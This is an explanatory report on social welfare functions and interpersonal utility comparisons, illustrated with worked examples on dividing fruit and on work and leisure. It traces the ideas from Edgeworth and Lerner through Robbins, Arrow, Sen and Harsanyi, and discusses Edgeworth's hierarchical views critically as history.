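# Social welfare functions for people with different tastes, and what they imply for aggregating preferences

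## What a social welfare function does, and where differing tastes enter

A social welfare function is a rule that ranks outcomes for a group from information about its members. Economists and philosophers use such rules to judge tax schedules, health budgets and other policies that help some people and hurt others. The best-known rules start with a number for each person's utility and combine the numbers, for example by adding them up. People's preferences determine which outcomes each person likes better, but not how one person's utility compares with another's, so an economist must choose how to compare them. This choice matters little if everyone likes the same things, but it can affect who gets what if their tastes differ.

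### Ten apples and ten pears

Suppose Ann and Ben have ten apples and ten pears to share. For Ann, one apple is worth three pears, however many of either she already has. Ben cares only about the total number of pieces of fruit he gets. What is the best division?

Giving Ann and Ben five apples and five pears each treats them alike, but Ann would be much happier, and Ben no worse off, if she traded her five pears for his five apples. Ann would then have ten apples and Ben ten pears, which is also what they could buy if each had ten coins and every piece of fruit cost one coin. This is an equal-budget allocation, in which each person picks a favourite bundle from the same budget. However, Ann gets the whole gain from the trade. If Ann instead gets eight apples, and Ben gets two apples and all ten pears, both prefer the result to five and five. Ann finds her eight apples exactly as good as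 six apples and six pears, which is six-tenths of all the fruit, and Ben finds his twelve pieces exactly as good as that too.

In *A Theory of Fairness and Social Welfare*, Fleurbaey and Maniquet (2011) compare equal budgets with equal fractions for two people who share two goods and have different preferences. They accept both as interpretations of "equal resources". In the fruit example, the two interpretations differ by two apples.

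### Rankings and numbers

Both methods use nothing about Ann and Ben except their preference orderings. A preference ordering is a person's ranking of options from better to worse, with no numbers attached. d'Aspremont (1985), in *Axioms for Social Welfare Orderings*, follows the usual practice of requiring the ordering to be complete (the person can compare any two options) and transitive (whoever ranks x above y and y above z also ranks x above z).

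A utility function assigns numbers to a person's options, with higher numbers for the options they prefer. Ann's can assign three points per apple and one per pear, and Ben's can assign one point per piece of fruit. The table applies these numbers to the three divisions above and to a fourth, in which Ann and Ben split the apples equally and Ben takes all the pears.

| Division | Ann's basket | Ben's basket | Ann's utility | Ben's utility | Sum | Sum with Ben's utility squared |
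|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal split | 5 apples, 5 pears | 5 apples, 5 pears | 20 | 10 | 30 | 120 |
| Equal budgets | 10 apples | 10 pears | 30 | 10 | 40 | 130 |
| Equal fractions | 8 apples | 2 apples, 10 pears | 24 | 12 | 36 | 168 |
| Apples halved | 5 apples | 5 apples, 10 pears | 15 | 15 | 30 | 240 |

Ben's numbers are all positive, so squaring them keeps their order, with 10, 12 and 15 becoming 100, 144 and 225. The squared numbers therefore describe his preferences as well as the old ones did. But the last column shows that equal budgets, which had the highest sum, drops to third place, and halving the apples rises to first.

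Utility is ordinal if only the ranking it gives has meaning. Any increasing transformation, including squaring, then serves just as well as the original function. Utility is cardinal if the size of differences also has meaning. In that case an economist may only multiply a person's numbers by a positive constant and add another constant, as in converting Celsius to Fahrenheit. This rules out squaring, but the division with the highest sum still depends on the scale chosen for each person. Doubling all of Ann's numbers preserves every ratio between her own gains, but each apple and each pear then adds more to the total in her basket than in Ben's, so the division with the highest sum gives her all twenty pieces. Dividing her original numbers by four instead gives Ben all twenty.

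The missing information is an interpersonal comparison, a judgement that one person is better off than another or gains more. In the notation of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Choice Theory*, a comparison of levels has the form Wᵢ(x) ≥ Wⱼ(y), meaning that person i under outcome x is at least as well off as person j under outcome y. A comparison of differences fixes the ratio of i's gain from one change to j's gain from another, [Wᵢ(x₁) − Wᵢ(y₁)] / [Wⱼ(x₂) − Wⱼ(y₂)]. We can have either comparison without the other. For example, I might know that Ben is worse off than Ann without knowing which of them would gain more from a change.

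### Four ways to combine the numbers

Take the utilities in the table at face value for a moment, as if someone had justified the scale.

The utilitarian sum ranks x at least as high as y when u₁(x) + … + uₙ(x) is at least as large as u₁(y) + … + uₙ(y). Equal budgets has the highest sum, 40. In moving from equal fractions to equal budgets, Ann gains 6 and Ben loses 2, and the ranking of the two depends only on how these differences compare. Adding 100 to Ben's utility in every row therefore leaves the order of the rows unchanged.

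Someone who wants to give extra weight to people who are badly off can transform each utility before adding. The transformation must be increasing and concave, so that each further point counts for less the more points a person already has. Philosophers call this view prioritarianism. A standard family of transformations is g(u) = u^(1−γ)/(1−γ), where a larger γ gives more priority to the worse off. With γ = 2, g(u) is −1/u, and equal fractions ranks first. It scores −(1/24 + 1/12) = −0.125, against −0.133 for both equal budgets and apples halved. With γ = ½, which amounts to adding square roots, equal budgets still ranks first. A rule of this kind also needs a meaningful zero, because adding the same amount to every utility can change the ranking. Adding 20 points to every utility in the table puts equal budgets narrowly first again under γ = 2.

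Maximin ranks outcomes by the utility of the worst-off person. The lowest utilities in the four rows are 10, 10, 12 and 15, so halving the apples ranks first. Maximin ties the equal split with equal budgets because Ben has 10 in both, even though Ann has 30 with equal budgets and only 20 with the equal split. Leximin breaks such ties by comparing the next worst-off person, and so on up, so it ranks equal budgets above the equal split.

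The plain sum, the γ = 2 sum and maximin each rank a different one of these four divisions first, which is a disagreement about ethics. Separately, the choice of utility scale can change any of these results. Blackorby and Bossert (2004), in *Interpersonal comparisons of well-being*, work out which changes of scale leave each ranking unchanged. Maximin and leximin rankings stay the same under any increasing transformation applied equally to everyone's utilities. The sum's ranking stays the same if everyone's utilities are multiplied by the same positive number, but may change if they are all squared. Rescaling only one person's utilities can change the ranking under any of the four rules. For example, if Ben's utilities are tripled and Ann's are left alone, the maximin order reverses, with equal budgets first and apples halved last.

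In *Marc Fleurbaey and François Maniquet, A Theory of Fairness and Social Welfare*, a review of their book, Adler favors social welfare functions that use comparable utilities, which put people with different preferences on a common scale. He has proposed a way to construct such utilities, but concedes that neither his method nor anyone else's is well established. This matters because his main criticism of the book depends on having such a scale.

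### Pareto, welfarism and resourcism

The Pareto principle needs no common scale. It holds that one outcome is better than another if everyone prefers it. Ann and Ben both prefer equal fractions to the equal split, so equal fractions is better, whatever numbers anyone attaches to their preferences. A stronger version requires only that someone gains and nobody loses. It ranks equal budgets above the equal split, as leximin and the utilitarian sum do and maximin does not. Pareto indifference holds that two outcomes are equally good if everyone is indifferent between them. These principles often leave outcomes unranked. Ann prefers equal budgets to equal fractions and equal fractions to apples halved, and Ben has the opposite order, so the principles do not rank any of these three outcomes against another.

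Welfarism is the view that outcomes should be ranked only by individuals' utilities. All four rules above are welfarist. An example that Amartya Sen published in 1979, and that d'Aspremont reprints, shows how much this view leaves out. A rich person has utility 10 and a poor person has 4. In a second outcome, they have 8 and 7. In one version, a redistributive tax causes the change. In another, the rich person is a cheerful motorcyclist who falls into a ditch, and the poor person is a morose pedestrian who did not cause the accident but enjoys it. The utilities are the same in both versions, so a welfarist who approves of the tax must also rank the accident above no accident.

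d'Aspremont adds that the objection bites hardest when utility stands for raw pleasure or desire, and less hard when the utilities already embody some moral filtering. Welfarists also have a reply. If one outcome counts as better than another although it is better for nobody, then, as Blackorby and Bossert argue, society may end up making empty gestures that benefit no one and perhaps harm some.

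Resourcism is the view that justice concerns people's shares of resources, not the satisfaction they draw from them. In the last row of the table, Ben has as many apples as Ann and all the pears, yet both score 15 because Ann happens to get three points for each apple. A resourcist would compare only the fruit and conclude that Ben has more. One possible fix for the scale is to give everyone the same top score for their favourite outcome and the same bottom score for their worst. But according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on social choice, a modest person on a diet of cheap food may then count as no better or worse off than someone whom only caviar satisfies, and it is not obvious that this is fair. A taste for caviar is an expensive taste, meaning that its holder needs more resources than others to reach the same satisfaction.

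Resourcism also runs into difficulty when preferences differ. As in the fruit example, identical baskets can be worse for everyone than some other division, and it is unclear what should count as an equal share.

### Why the problem is mild with one good and one set of preferences

Suppose instead that the only good is money and that everyone prefers more of it to less. Then everyone agrees that whoever has less is worse off, and an economist can reasonably use one utility function for everybody. The transfer principle, that moving resources from a better-off to a worse-off person without reversing their order is an improvement, looks like common sense. With a fixed total, most of the rules also agree. If 100 coins are to go to two people and utility is the square root of money, a 50–50 split yields a sum of 14.1 and an 80–20 split yields 13.4, and maximin also favours 50–50. The sum favours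 equality here only because of the shape of the utility function. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Economics and Economic Justice* stresses this point, since a utilitarian has no objection to unequal utilities as such. The choice of utility scale still matters when redistribution is wasteful. Starting from 80–20, take 20 coins from the richer person and let only 10 reach the poorer. The sum of square roots falls, but the sum of logarithms rises, and maximin also favours the transfer because the poorer person has more. The rules then disagree about how much to sacrifice for the worse off, but there is still agreement about who the worse off are, which there is not in Ann and Ben's case.

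### Tastes, needs and skills

People differ in their needs and productivity as well as their preferences. Suppose Carla, Dev and Eli all end the month less satisfied than Ann. Carla has Ann's income but enjoys only imported fish. Dev also has Ann's income but spends a third of it on medicine. Eli works as many hours as Ann but earns half as much because he produces less per hour.

Carla differs from Ann in taste, meaning what she prefers among the things her money can buy. Dev has a greater need: he requires more resources than Ann to live equally well, even if they want the same life. Eli has a lower productive skill, so he earns less for an hour of work. A welfarist who compares only utilities has no reason to treat the three differently if their utilities are equally low. Resourcists usually do distinguish them. They see medical need and low skill as a shortage of resources, in Dev's body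 or in Eli's earning power, and so as grounds for compensation, but they hold Carla responsible for her taste for fish. Equal incomes are also not a sensible target when needs differ, since Dev would need more than Ann to live as well as she does.

Economists who study fair division have turned this contrast into two principles, set out in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on normative economics. The compensation principle requires that people with the same preferences end up with equally good bundles, so that Eli does not lose out to someone with his tastes and a better wage. The reward principle requires that people with the same skills not envy one another's bundles, so that nobody gets special treatment for having unusual preferences. These principles can conflict. Elisha Pazner and David Schmeidler found in 1974 that when skills are unequal, and some highly skilled people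 strongly dislike work, there may be no efficient division of work and goods in which nobody envies anybody.

The categories can also be hard to tell apart in practice. Someone who earns a high wage but prefers short hours can have the same annual income as Eli, who works long hours at a low wage. A tax office that sees only income cannot know whether that income reflects a preference for short hours or a lack of skill.

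## 1880s to 1940s: from summing pleasures to ranking preferences

The utilitarian economists of the late nineteenth century took utility to be an amount of pleasure, which one person could have more of than another, so they did not think they had to choose a scale for it. They ranked outcomes by total pleasure. If everyone gets the same pleasure from the same amount of money, this ranking favours equal shares.

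### Why equal shares give the highest sum

Suppose n people share a fixed amount of money, M, and all have the same utility function, u. Each extra coin adds utility, but less than the one before, so u is strictly concave. If one person has a coins and another has a smaller number, b, we can move t coins from the first to the second, where t is at most half the gap between them. The first person loses u(a) − u(a − t) and the second gains u(b + t) − u(b). The second person gains more than the first loses, because each coin adds more utility to a smaller amount of money, so the sum of utilities rises. Since such a transfer improves any unequal division, the sum is highest when everyone has M/n.

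Marginal utility is the utility that one more coin adds. The sum is highest when marginal utility is the same for everybody, because otherwise moving a coin to someone for whom it adds more would raise the sum. If everyone has the same u, equal marginal utility means equal money.

If people get different amounts of pleasure from the same amount of money, we can write person i's utility as kᵢu(mᵢ), where mᵢ is the person's money and kᵢ is a positive multiplier. The sum of utilities is now highest when kᵢu′(mᵢ) is the same for everyone, where u′ is the slope of u. Suppose u is the square root and Ann gets twice as much pleasure as Ben from any amount of money. The sum is then highest when Ann has four times as much money as Ben, or 80 coins out of 100. It equals 2√80 + √20 = 22.4, compared with 21.2 for a 50–50 split. We can't infer Ann's multiplier from what she chooses for herself, because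 doubling all her utilities doesn't change her preference ordering.

### Edgeworth's capacity for pleasure

Edgeworth's essay *The Hedonical Calculus* (1879) works out who should get what when people differ in this way. It starts from the axiom that pleasure can be measured and compared between people. Edgeworth suggested using the smallest increase in pleasure a person can notice as the unit, and counting it the same for everyone. He took the idea from psychophysics, the experimental study of how sensation grows with stimulus. He defined one person as having a greater capacity for happiness than another if he gets more pleasure from any given amount of wealth and also more extra pleasure from any given addition to it.

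The second part of this definition determines the division. Once everyone has enough wealth to reach the zero point of happiness, the rest is handed out in small increments. The first goes to someone with the highest capacity, because it adds the most pleasure there. The next goes to another person with the highest capacity, since the first recipient would now get less pleasure from a second increment. Eventually the people in this class have so much that a further increment would add more pleasure one class down, so that class starts to receive a share too. People of equal capacity end up with equal wealth, and people of greater capacity with more. Edgeworth made an exception for famine. If having nothing is infinitely painful, the best division approaches equality as the total shrinks, even between people of unequal capacity.

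He argued in the same way that those who tire least should work so much more than the others that they end up more tired.

Edgeworth also considered how anyone could know each person's capacity. He admitted that precise measurement was not yet possible, but thought that rough judgements were, and that better examinations and "hedonimetry" might improve them. He found the objection that capacity is a product of education hardly tenable given what was known about heredity. He then used supposed differences in capacity to defend the privileges of birth, talent and the male sex. John Stuart Mill had attributed to Jeremy Bentham the maxim "everybody to count for one, nobody for more than one". Edgeworth wanted people to apply it "very cautiously" until there was a science of measuring pleasure. Guidi's *Everybody to count for one, nobody for more than one* traces the maxim's history from Bentham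 to Pigou.

The multiplier k comes from a book Edgeworth published two years earlier. According to *Edgeworth's exact and naturally weighted evolutionary utilitarianism* (Baccini, 2025), the book gives the pleasure of any sentient being as k(f(y) − f(β)), where y is the stimulus, β is the lowest stimulus that gives the being any pleasure, and f is increasing and concave. The threshold β only subtracts a constant, so it doesn't affect the best division as long as everyone is above it. The capacity k does affect the division, and Edgeworth tied it to a being's place in the "order of evolution". He wrote that sound utilitarianism had never meant Mr. Pongo, a gorilla famous at the time, to count for one. He applied the same scheme to human groups, though in 1877 he still recommended equality between those he considered close to one another in evolution.

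Peter Newman, an earlier interpreter, thought that Edgeworth's theory was milder until eugenics spoiled it in the 1879 essay. Baccini replies that the hierarchy was there from the start. The 1877 book supports Baccini on the dating, since it already links k to evolution. But the formula doesn't by itself imply a hierarchy. It gives equal shares if everyone has the same k, and larger shares to higher classes if k rises with class. A utilitarian who rejects Edgeworth's views on class and sex still needs some basis for assigning values of k, and setting them all to 1 is also an assumption.

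One way to avoid guessing at capacities is to define the unit of utility by money. Fisher tried this in *Mathematical investigations in the theory of value and prices*, measuring each person's utility in units of that person's own marginal utility of money. Everyone's last dollar then counts the same, and total utility in the market is at its maximum. But it would be at its maximum however unequal incomes were. Fisher conceded that one may justly object that a dollar's marginal utility to one person cannot be equated with its marginal utility to another.

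### Lerner's argument from ignorance

Abba Lerner looked for an argument for equality that did not depend on knowing anyone's capacity. In *Mr. Lerner on "The Economics of Control"*, a review of Lerner's 1944 book, Meade (1945) called Lerner's proof "interesting and elegant".

In the 100-coin example, suppose that either Ann or Ben gets twice as much pleasure as the other from any amount of money, but nobody knows which. A 50–50 split yields a sum of 21.2 in either case. An 80–20 split yields 22.4, a gain of 1.1, if the larger share goes to the person with the greater capacity for pleasure. If it goes to the other person, the sum is √80 + 2√20 = 17.9, a loss of 3.3. With even odds the average is 20.1, so the equal split is better. The same holds for any number of people and any concave utility functions, provided that each person is equally likely to have each function. Everyone's expected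 utility from an amount of money is then the average of the same functions. This average is concave and the same for everyone, so equal shares give the highest expected sum.

Friedman (1947), in *Lerner on the Economics of Control*, objected that Lerner had derived even odds from "equal ignorance", treating ignorance of who has the greater capacity as knowledge that the chances are equal. To repair the argument, Friedman assumed that income is statistically independent of capacity and sorted people into classes by their capacities, whatever these are. Every class then has the same average income. Within a class everyone has the same utility function, so by the equal-split result each member should get the class average. Since these averages are equal, everyone should get the same income.

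The repair is rigorous, but independence is a strong assumption. It excludes any policy that moves money from one capacity class to another, the kind Edgeworth wanted. Lerner's argument therefore defends equality only while no test can show who has the greater capacity. If a test showed that Ann had twice Ben's capacity, a utilitarian would again have to give her 80 coins.

The two reviewers also described the argument differently. Meade presented it as valid "even although we cannot directly compare the satisfactions of different individuals". But Friedman's list of its essential assumptions began with the assumption that it makes sense to call one person's satisfaction greater than another's and that it is appropriate to add them. The numerical example supports Friedman. It assumes that either Ann or Ben has twice the other's capacity for pleasure, though not which one, and if "twice as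 much pleasure" has no meaning between two people, there are no gains and losses to average.

Friedman also lists diminishing marginal utility and two further assumptions that are doubtful as descriptions of an economy. One is that a person's satisfaction depends only on his own income. Meade pointed out that a neighbour's top hat or diamond ring can make an envious person less satisfied. The other is that total income does not depend on how it is distributed. Lerner knew this was false and concluded that equality has to be balanced against incentives to produce. Friedman suggested equalising resources instead of incomes, for example through training and inheritance taxes, since this might interfere less with production.

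Dividing income, as Lerner did, has an advantage over dividing goods when tastes differ, because Ann can spend her half on apples and Ben can spend his on pears. It works less well if they also differ in how much they want to work, since whoever works longer would have to hand over part of the extra pay.

### Robbins's objection

By the time Friedman wrote, many economists had stopped comparing different people's satisfactions. Policy advice had long relied on such comparisons. Arthur Pigou's *The Economics of Welfare*, for instance, set out to connect changes in distribution that favour the poor with changes in economic welfare. In 1932 Lionel Robbins argued that science could not support these comparisons, and that anyone who made one was making a value judgement. If Ann gives up three pears for an apple, we learn how she ranks her own options. We can learn how Ben ranks his in the same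 way, but we still don't know whether Ann's pleasure is greater than Ben's.

Many of Robbins's readers took this as a reason for economists to avoid interpersonal comparisons. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on normative economics, Robbins explained in 1981 that he considered these comparisons useful and necessary, and had only wanted to make clear that they are normative.

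Pearce (2021), in *Individual and Social Welfare*, blames the harsher reading on logical positivism, the philosophical view that only statements verifiable by observation have meaning. He quotes Paul Samuelson's 1947 statement that every assumption either restricts the data "or is meaningless". To show what economists lose by keeping only preference orderings, Pearce imagines choosing between options x and y for five young children. Four prefer x and one prefers y, which seems to favour x. Then he learns that x gives each of the four a choice of 1,001 toys instead of 1,000, and that the fifth child has a fatal illness that will be treated only under y. He switches to y at once, although no child's ordering has changed.

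Pearce acknowledges that this new information is about the options, not about the children's preferences. In a second version, he learns only that the four children barely care, while x would devastate the fifth, and he again leans towards y. Both versions show that a decision-maker would want to know more than orderings. Neither provides a way to measure this extra information, and Pearce calls his own estimates guesses. Robbins's later position allows such guesses as long as nobody presents them as measurements.

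Economists including Nicholas Kaldor and John Hicks tried to do without comparing people's welfare. This left them with the Pareto principle, which rarely settles policy questions because most policies hurt someone. In 1939 they proposed extending it with compensation tests. A change passes Kaldor's test if the winners could compensate the losers and still come out ahead. It passes Hicks's test if the losers could not have paid the winners to give it up. Suppose a policy gains Ann 30 coins and costs Ben 20. It passes Kaldor's test, since Ann could pay Ben 20 and keep 10. If she does pay, nobody loses and the Pareto principle is enough. If she doesn't, Ben is 20 coins poorer, and it is hard to see why he should care that she could have paid. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy also notes that a compensation test can rank each of two situations above the other. Such tests also tend to favour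 the rich, who can offer more for what they want.

### Bergson and Samuelson: a social welfare function from orderings

Like the utilitarians, Abram Bergson in 1938 and Samuelson in 1947 wanted a complete ranking of outcomes, but they accepted that it should use only people's preference orderings as information about their tastes. Economists usually write their social welfare function as W(U₁(x), …, Uₙ(x)), where Uᵢ(x) is person i's utility in outcome x.

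This rule does not need comparable utilities. An economist first decides how outcomes should rank, given everybody's preference orderings, and then finds a W and utility functions that reproduce this ranking. If somebody later squares Ben's utilities, W has to change to undo the squaring. For example, if W was the sum of Ann's and Ben's utilities, it becomes the sum of Ann's utility and the square root of Ben's new one. The ranking of the fruit divisions stays the same, whereas under the old view, squaring Ben's utilities put a different division first.

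When there is only one good and everyone has the same preferences, this approach can leave the utilitarian formula unchanged. Piacquadio (2016), in *A Fairness Justification of Utilitarianism*, points out that the sum u(m₁) + … + u(mₙ) has two readings. In the older reading, u measures pleasure, and it is concave because each extra unit of money adds less pleasure. In the other, society chooses u. It chooses the same u for everyone because the rule should treat people alike, an increasing u because more for all is better, and a concave u because transfers from richer to poorer are improvements. If u has the same shape in both readings, they rank every division of income identically, but Robbins's objection applies only to the first.

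People with different tastes need different utility functions, so requiring the same function for everyone no longer determines the scale, but fairness principles still can. In the example of the ten apples and ten pears, a basket scores t if its owner finds it exactly as good as the fraction t of all the fruit. Ann and Ben then both score 0.6 under equal fractions, while under equal budgets Ann scores 0.75 and Ben 0.5. These scores depend only on which baskets a person finds equally good, so squaring or doubling someone's utilities doesn't change them. Comparing Ann's score with Ben's is an interpersonal comparison, but it is based on a decision about fairness rather than on how much pleasure each of them gets.

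According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Bergson and Samuelson had this in mind but never specified the fairness principles. Someone who thinks equal budgets are the fair division would object to the scores above, because they give Ben a lower score than Ann in that division. Kenneth Arrow's 1951 impossibility theorem helped persuade most economists that orderings were not enough.

### Two workers and a change of units

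Many economists therefore kept adding up utilities, now using functions they had estimated from people's behaviour. Piacquadio gives an example of how this can go wrong. Two workers, A and B, each have one unit of time to divide between work and leisure. Each produces $27 of output per unit of time worked, and they can share the output in any way. A's utility is c^(2/3) × L^(1/3), where c is consumption in dollars and L is leisure. B's is c^(1/3) × L^(2/3), so B cares more about leisure.

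If neither worker took any leisure, they would produce 54 dollars of output. Each unit of leisure costs 27 dollars of output, so every efficient allocation divides the 54 dollars between the two workers, who each spend their share on consumption and on leisure priced at 27 dollars a unit. A spends two-thirds of any budget on consumption and one-third on leisure. B spends one-third on consumption and two-thirds on leisure until the budget reaches 40.5 dollars, when B has the maximum leisure of 1 unit and spends anything further on consumption.

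With equal budgets of 27 dollars, A consumes 18 and has 1/3 of a unit of leisure, while B consumes 9 and has 2/3. Neither worker would rather have the other's bundle. But the utilitarian sum is highest when A consumes 36 and has 2/3 of a unit of leisure, while B works all the time and consumes nothing. This is because each dollar of budget adds 0.176 to A's utility and at most 0.059 to B's. Maximin goes too far in the other direction, giving A 9 dollars of consumption and 1/6 of a unit of leisure, and B 13.5 dollars and a full unit, so A does all the work and still consumes less than B.

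In Piacquadio's story, two analysts, Dana and Terrence, estimate the workers' preferences and agree on the exponents. Dana measures consumption in dollars and Terrence in thousands of dollars. Terrence's figures are therefore 1,000 times smaller, which divides A's utility by 1,000^(2/3) = 100 and B's by 1,000^(1/3) = 10. Both workers' preference orderings stay the same, but A's weight relative to B's falls tenfold.

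Piacquadio's paper stops at the change in weights, and this report adds the calculation of what Terrence's sum recommends. With consumption measured in thousands of dollars, each dollar of budget adds about 0.0018 to A's utility. It adds about 0.0059 to B's utility up to 40.5 dollars and less after that, but even the last of the 54 dollars adds 0.0037, about twice what it would add for A. The sum therefore gives the whole budget to B, who consumes 27 dollars and never works, while A works all the time and gets nothing. The table compares four allocations, with all consumption in dollars.

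| Allocation | A's bundle | B's bundle | A's utility (dollars) | B's utility (dollars) | Sum (dollars) | Sum (thousands) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest sum in dollars | (36, 2/3) | (0, 0) | 9.52 | 0 | 9.52 | 0.095 |
| Equal budgets | (18, 1/3) | (9, 2/3) | 4.76 | 1.59 | 6.35 | 0.206 |
| Maximin in dollars | (9, 1/6) | (27/2, 1) | 2.38 | 2.38 | 4.76 | 0.262 |
| Highest sum in thousands | (0, 0) | (27, 1) | 0 | 3.00 | 3.00 | 0.300 |

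The change of units reverses the order of all four. If A and B have the same bundle, A's utility divided by B's is (c/L)^(1/3), so A scores higher whenever the number for consumption is greater than the number for leisure. Measured in dollars, consumption is typically a number like 9 or 18, and leisure is at most 1. Measured in thousands of dollars, the same consumption is 0.009 or 0.018, and B scores higher. The order switches at a unit of 27 dollars, where each dollar of budget adds as much to B's utility as to A's, as long as B still does some work.

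Maximin also depends on the unit, but in the opposite direction. At equal budgets, B has the lower utility when amounts are measured in dollars, so maximin favours B. In thousands of dollars, A has the lower utility (0.048 against 0.159), so maximin favours A and picks roughly (27.7, 0.51) for A and (4.2, 0.31) for B. These calculations are also this report's own.

All four allocations in the table are efficient, so the Pareto principle cannot rank them. Compensation tests cannot rank them either. No winner could fully compensate the loser and still gain, so every move between them fails Kaldor's test. For the same reason, every move passes Hicks's test, in both directions.

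A utilitarian of Edgeworth's kind could reply that Dana and Terrence have left out the multipliers. If pleasure is a real quantity, each worker has a correct multiplier, and an analyst who switches from dollars to thousands must adjust the multipliers to keep the pleasures the same. That is right, but the analysts have data only on choices, and they cannot infer the multipliers from those. Piacquadio concludes that comparing the two workers is an ethical decision, which should not be left to data analysts, and he derives the scale in his own criterion from fairness axioms. The equal-budget allocation is the same in dollars and in thousands, because A and B each pick a favourite bundle, and the unit does not affect which one they pick.

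## 1951 to 1977: Arrow's theorem and Harsanyi's common scale

Dana and Terrence disagreed because they were adding up numbers. A rule that used only preference orderings would give both the same answer. In 1951 Kenneth Arrow proved that no such rule satisfies a few conditions that seem hard to reject.

### Arrow's conditions

Arrow wanted a procedure that someone could fix before knowing anyone's preferences. It has to rank three or more options for a group of two or more people, and the ranking must be complete and transitive whatever orderings the people turn out to have. He added three conditions:

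- Weak Pareto: if everyone prefers one option to another, it ranks higher.
- Independence of irrelevant alternatives: the ranking of two options depends only on how people rank those two.
- Non-dictatorship: there is nobody whose strict preferences always become the group's.

No procedure satisfies all of these conditions. The proof is short for two people. Suppose a town can build a library, a pool or a park, and that the rule ranks the library above the pool whenever Ann prefers the library and Ben prefers the pool. Let Ann rank the library first, the pool second and the park third, and let Ben rank the pool above both others. The library beats the pool by assumption, and the pool beats the park because both people prefer it, so by transitivity the library beats the park. But we haven't said how Ben ranks the library against the park, and under independence the town's ranking of those two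 can depend only on how Ann and Ben rank them. Ann therefore gets her way on this pair whatever Ben thinks. The same argument extends her power to every other pair, which makes her a dictator.

If the rule had sided with Ben at the start, he would be the dictator. Declaring a tie between the library and the pool doesn't avoid a dictator either. If Ben ranks the pool first, the park second and the library third, the library ties with the pool and the pool beats the park, so the library must beat the park. Ann then gets her way on the library and the park, and the same argument makes her the dictator.

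Larger groups might try majority rule, which satisfies all three conditions but can produce cycles, where A beats B, B beats C and C beats A. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, it avoids cycles when options lie along a single line and everyone prefers those nearer to their own favourite. Ways of dividing goods don't fit this pattern. If three people vote on how to share a sum of money, and each cares only about his own share, every division loses to another that takes from one person and gives to the other two.

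### The information these conditions exclude

Since the rule's only inputs are orderings, it can't use the strength of anyone's preferences or any comparison between Ann and Ben. Independence also excludes how the two options compare with other options. Suppose we are deciding whether to move some fruit from Ann to Ben. Under Arrow's condition, we may consider only that Ann is against it and Ben is for it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that it also seems relevant whether both of them think Ann has the better basket. But that depends on how they rank a third division, in which they have swapped baskets, so the condition excludes it.

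Independence also rules out the fairness scores used in the fruit example, and any Bergson–Samuelson function based on them. The scores use only preference orderings, but each one compares a person's basket with a fraction of all the fruit, and that fraction may not appear in either of the divisions we are ranking.

d'Aspremont and Gevers (2002), in *Social welfare functionals and interpersonal comparability*, think that Arrow's framework suits political decisions, where a procedure has to take people's preferences as they are. They think it suits ethical judgements about distribution much less well, because it leaves almost no room for a concern with equity. Even the simple view that everyone has the same concave utility function of income, and that society should maximise the sum, is out of its reach.

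### Sen's proposal

In 1970, Amartya Sen proposed that the rule should use people's utility functions instead of their orderings. Arrow's framework is then a special case, in which the social ranking must stay the same whenever the utility functions change but the orderings don't. If we also know something about how one person's utility compares with another's, the social ranking has to stay the same under fewer changes to the utility functions, so more rules are possible.

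| Rule | Comparisons between people that it needs | Changes of scale that never affect its ranking |
|---|---|---|
| Any rule that uses only orderings | None | A separate increasing transformation for each person |
| Utilitarian sum | Gains and losses | One positive multiplier for everyone, and a separate added constant for each person |
| Sum of u^(1−γ)/(1−γ) | Gains and losses, levels, and a common zero | One positive multiplier for everyone |
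| Maximin and leximin | Levels | One increasing transformation for everyone |

Cardinal utility without comparisons between people is not enough to escape Arrow's theorem. Independence requires the rule to rank two options using only each person's utilities for those two. If Ann's utilities are 30 and 10, dividing by 20 and adding a half turns them into 2 and 1, and similar rescaling could turn them into any other pair in the same order. So the two numbers establish only which option she prefers.

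John Harsanyi, an economist who defended utilitarianism, thought that most everyday comparisons are of gains. His example in *Interpersonal Utility Comparisons* (2008) is choosing which friend should get a spare concert ticket. We want to know who would enjoy the concert most, and it doesn't matter who is better off to begin with. He also shows that if utilities are cardinal, comparing levels is enough to compare gains. Suppose Ann in one situation is exactly as well off as Ben in another, and the same is true of a second pair of situations in which both are better off. Ann's gain from her first situation to her second must then equal Ben's. This fixes the unit for comparing their other gains, much as two matching readings fix the conversion between two thermometers.

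Sen's framework leaves open where the comparisons come from. As d'Aspremont and Gevers explain, an observer has to choose comparable utilities before applying any of these rules, and other people may reject the choice. The framework can show which value judgements are compatible, but it can't settle a dispute about the scale. Harsanyi tried to derive the scale from people's preferences among risky options.

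### Harsanyi's aggregation theorem

In the 1940s John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern showed how to derive a cardinal utility function from a person's choices between lotteries. Suppose Ann prefers a concert to a film and a film to staying in, and is indifferent between the film and a lottery with a one-third chance of the concert and a two-thirds chance of staying in. If we give staying in a utility of 0 and the concert 3, the film must have a utility of 1. The step from film to concert is then twice as large as the step from staying in to film. If Ann's preferences satisfy the axioms of expected utility theory, we can assign numbers to all outcomes in this way, and she always prefers the lottery with the higher expected utility. The numbers are unique once we choose a zero and a unit, but the axioms don't relate Ann's unit to Ben's.

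In *Cardinal Welfare, Individualistic Ethics, and Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility* (1955), Harsanyi assumed that each person's preferences over lotteries satisfy the expected utility axioms, that the social ranking of lotteries does too, and that two lotteries are equally good if everyone is indifferent between them (Pareto indifference). He proved that the social ranking must then order lotteries by a weighted sum of individual utilities, a₁U₁(p) + … + aₙUₙ(p).

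To see why, suppose one outcome gives Ann and Ben a utility of 0 each, a second gives Ann 1 and Ben 0, and a third gives Ann 0 and Ben 1. Let the social utilities of these outcomes be 0, a and b. If a lottery gives the second outcome with chance s, the third with chance t, and the first otherwise, Ann's expected utility is s, Ben's is t, and society's is a·s + b·t. Any outcome that gives Ann s and Ben t for certain is as good for each of them as this lottery. By Pareto indifference, its social utility must also be a·s + b·t, which is a weighted sum of their utilities.

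For example, the argument excludes maximin applied to these utilities. If society evaluates a coin toss between (1, 0) and (0, 1) by its expected social utility, maximin ranks the toss below a guaranteed utility of one half each. Yet Ann and Ben are both indifferent between the two. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk, in *Harsanyi’s Utilitarian Theorems without Tears*, credit Harsanyi with the first compelling arguments for adding up utilities, a step that Mill, Sidgwick and Hare had taken for granted.

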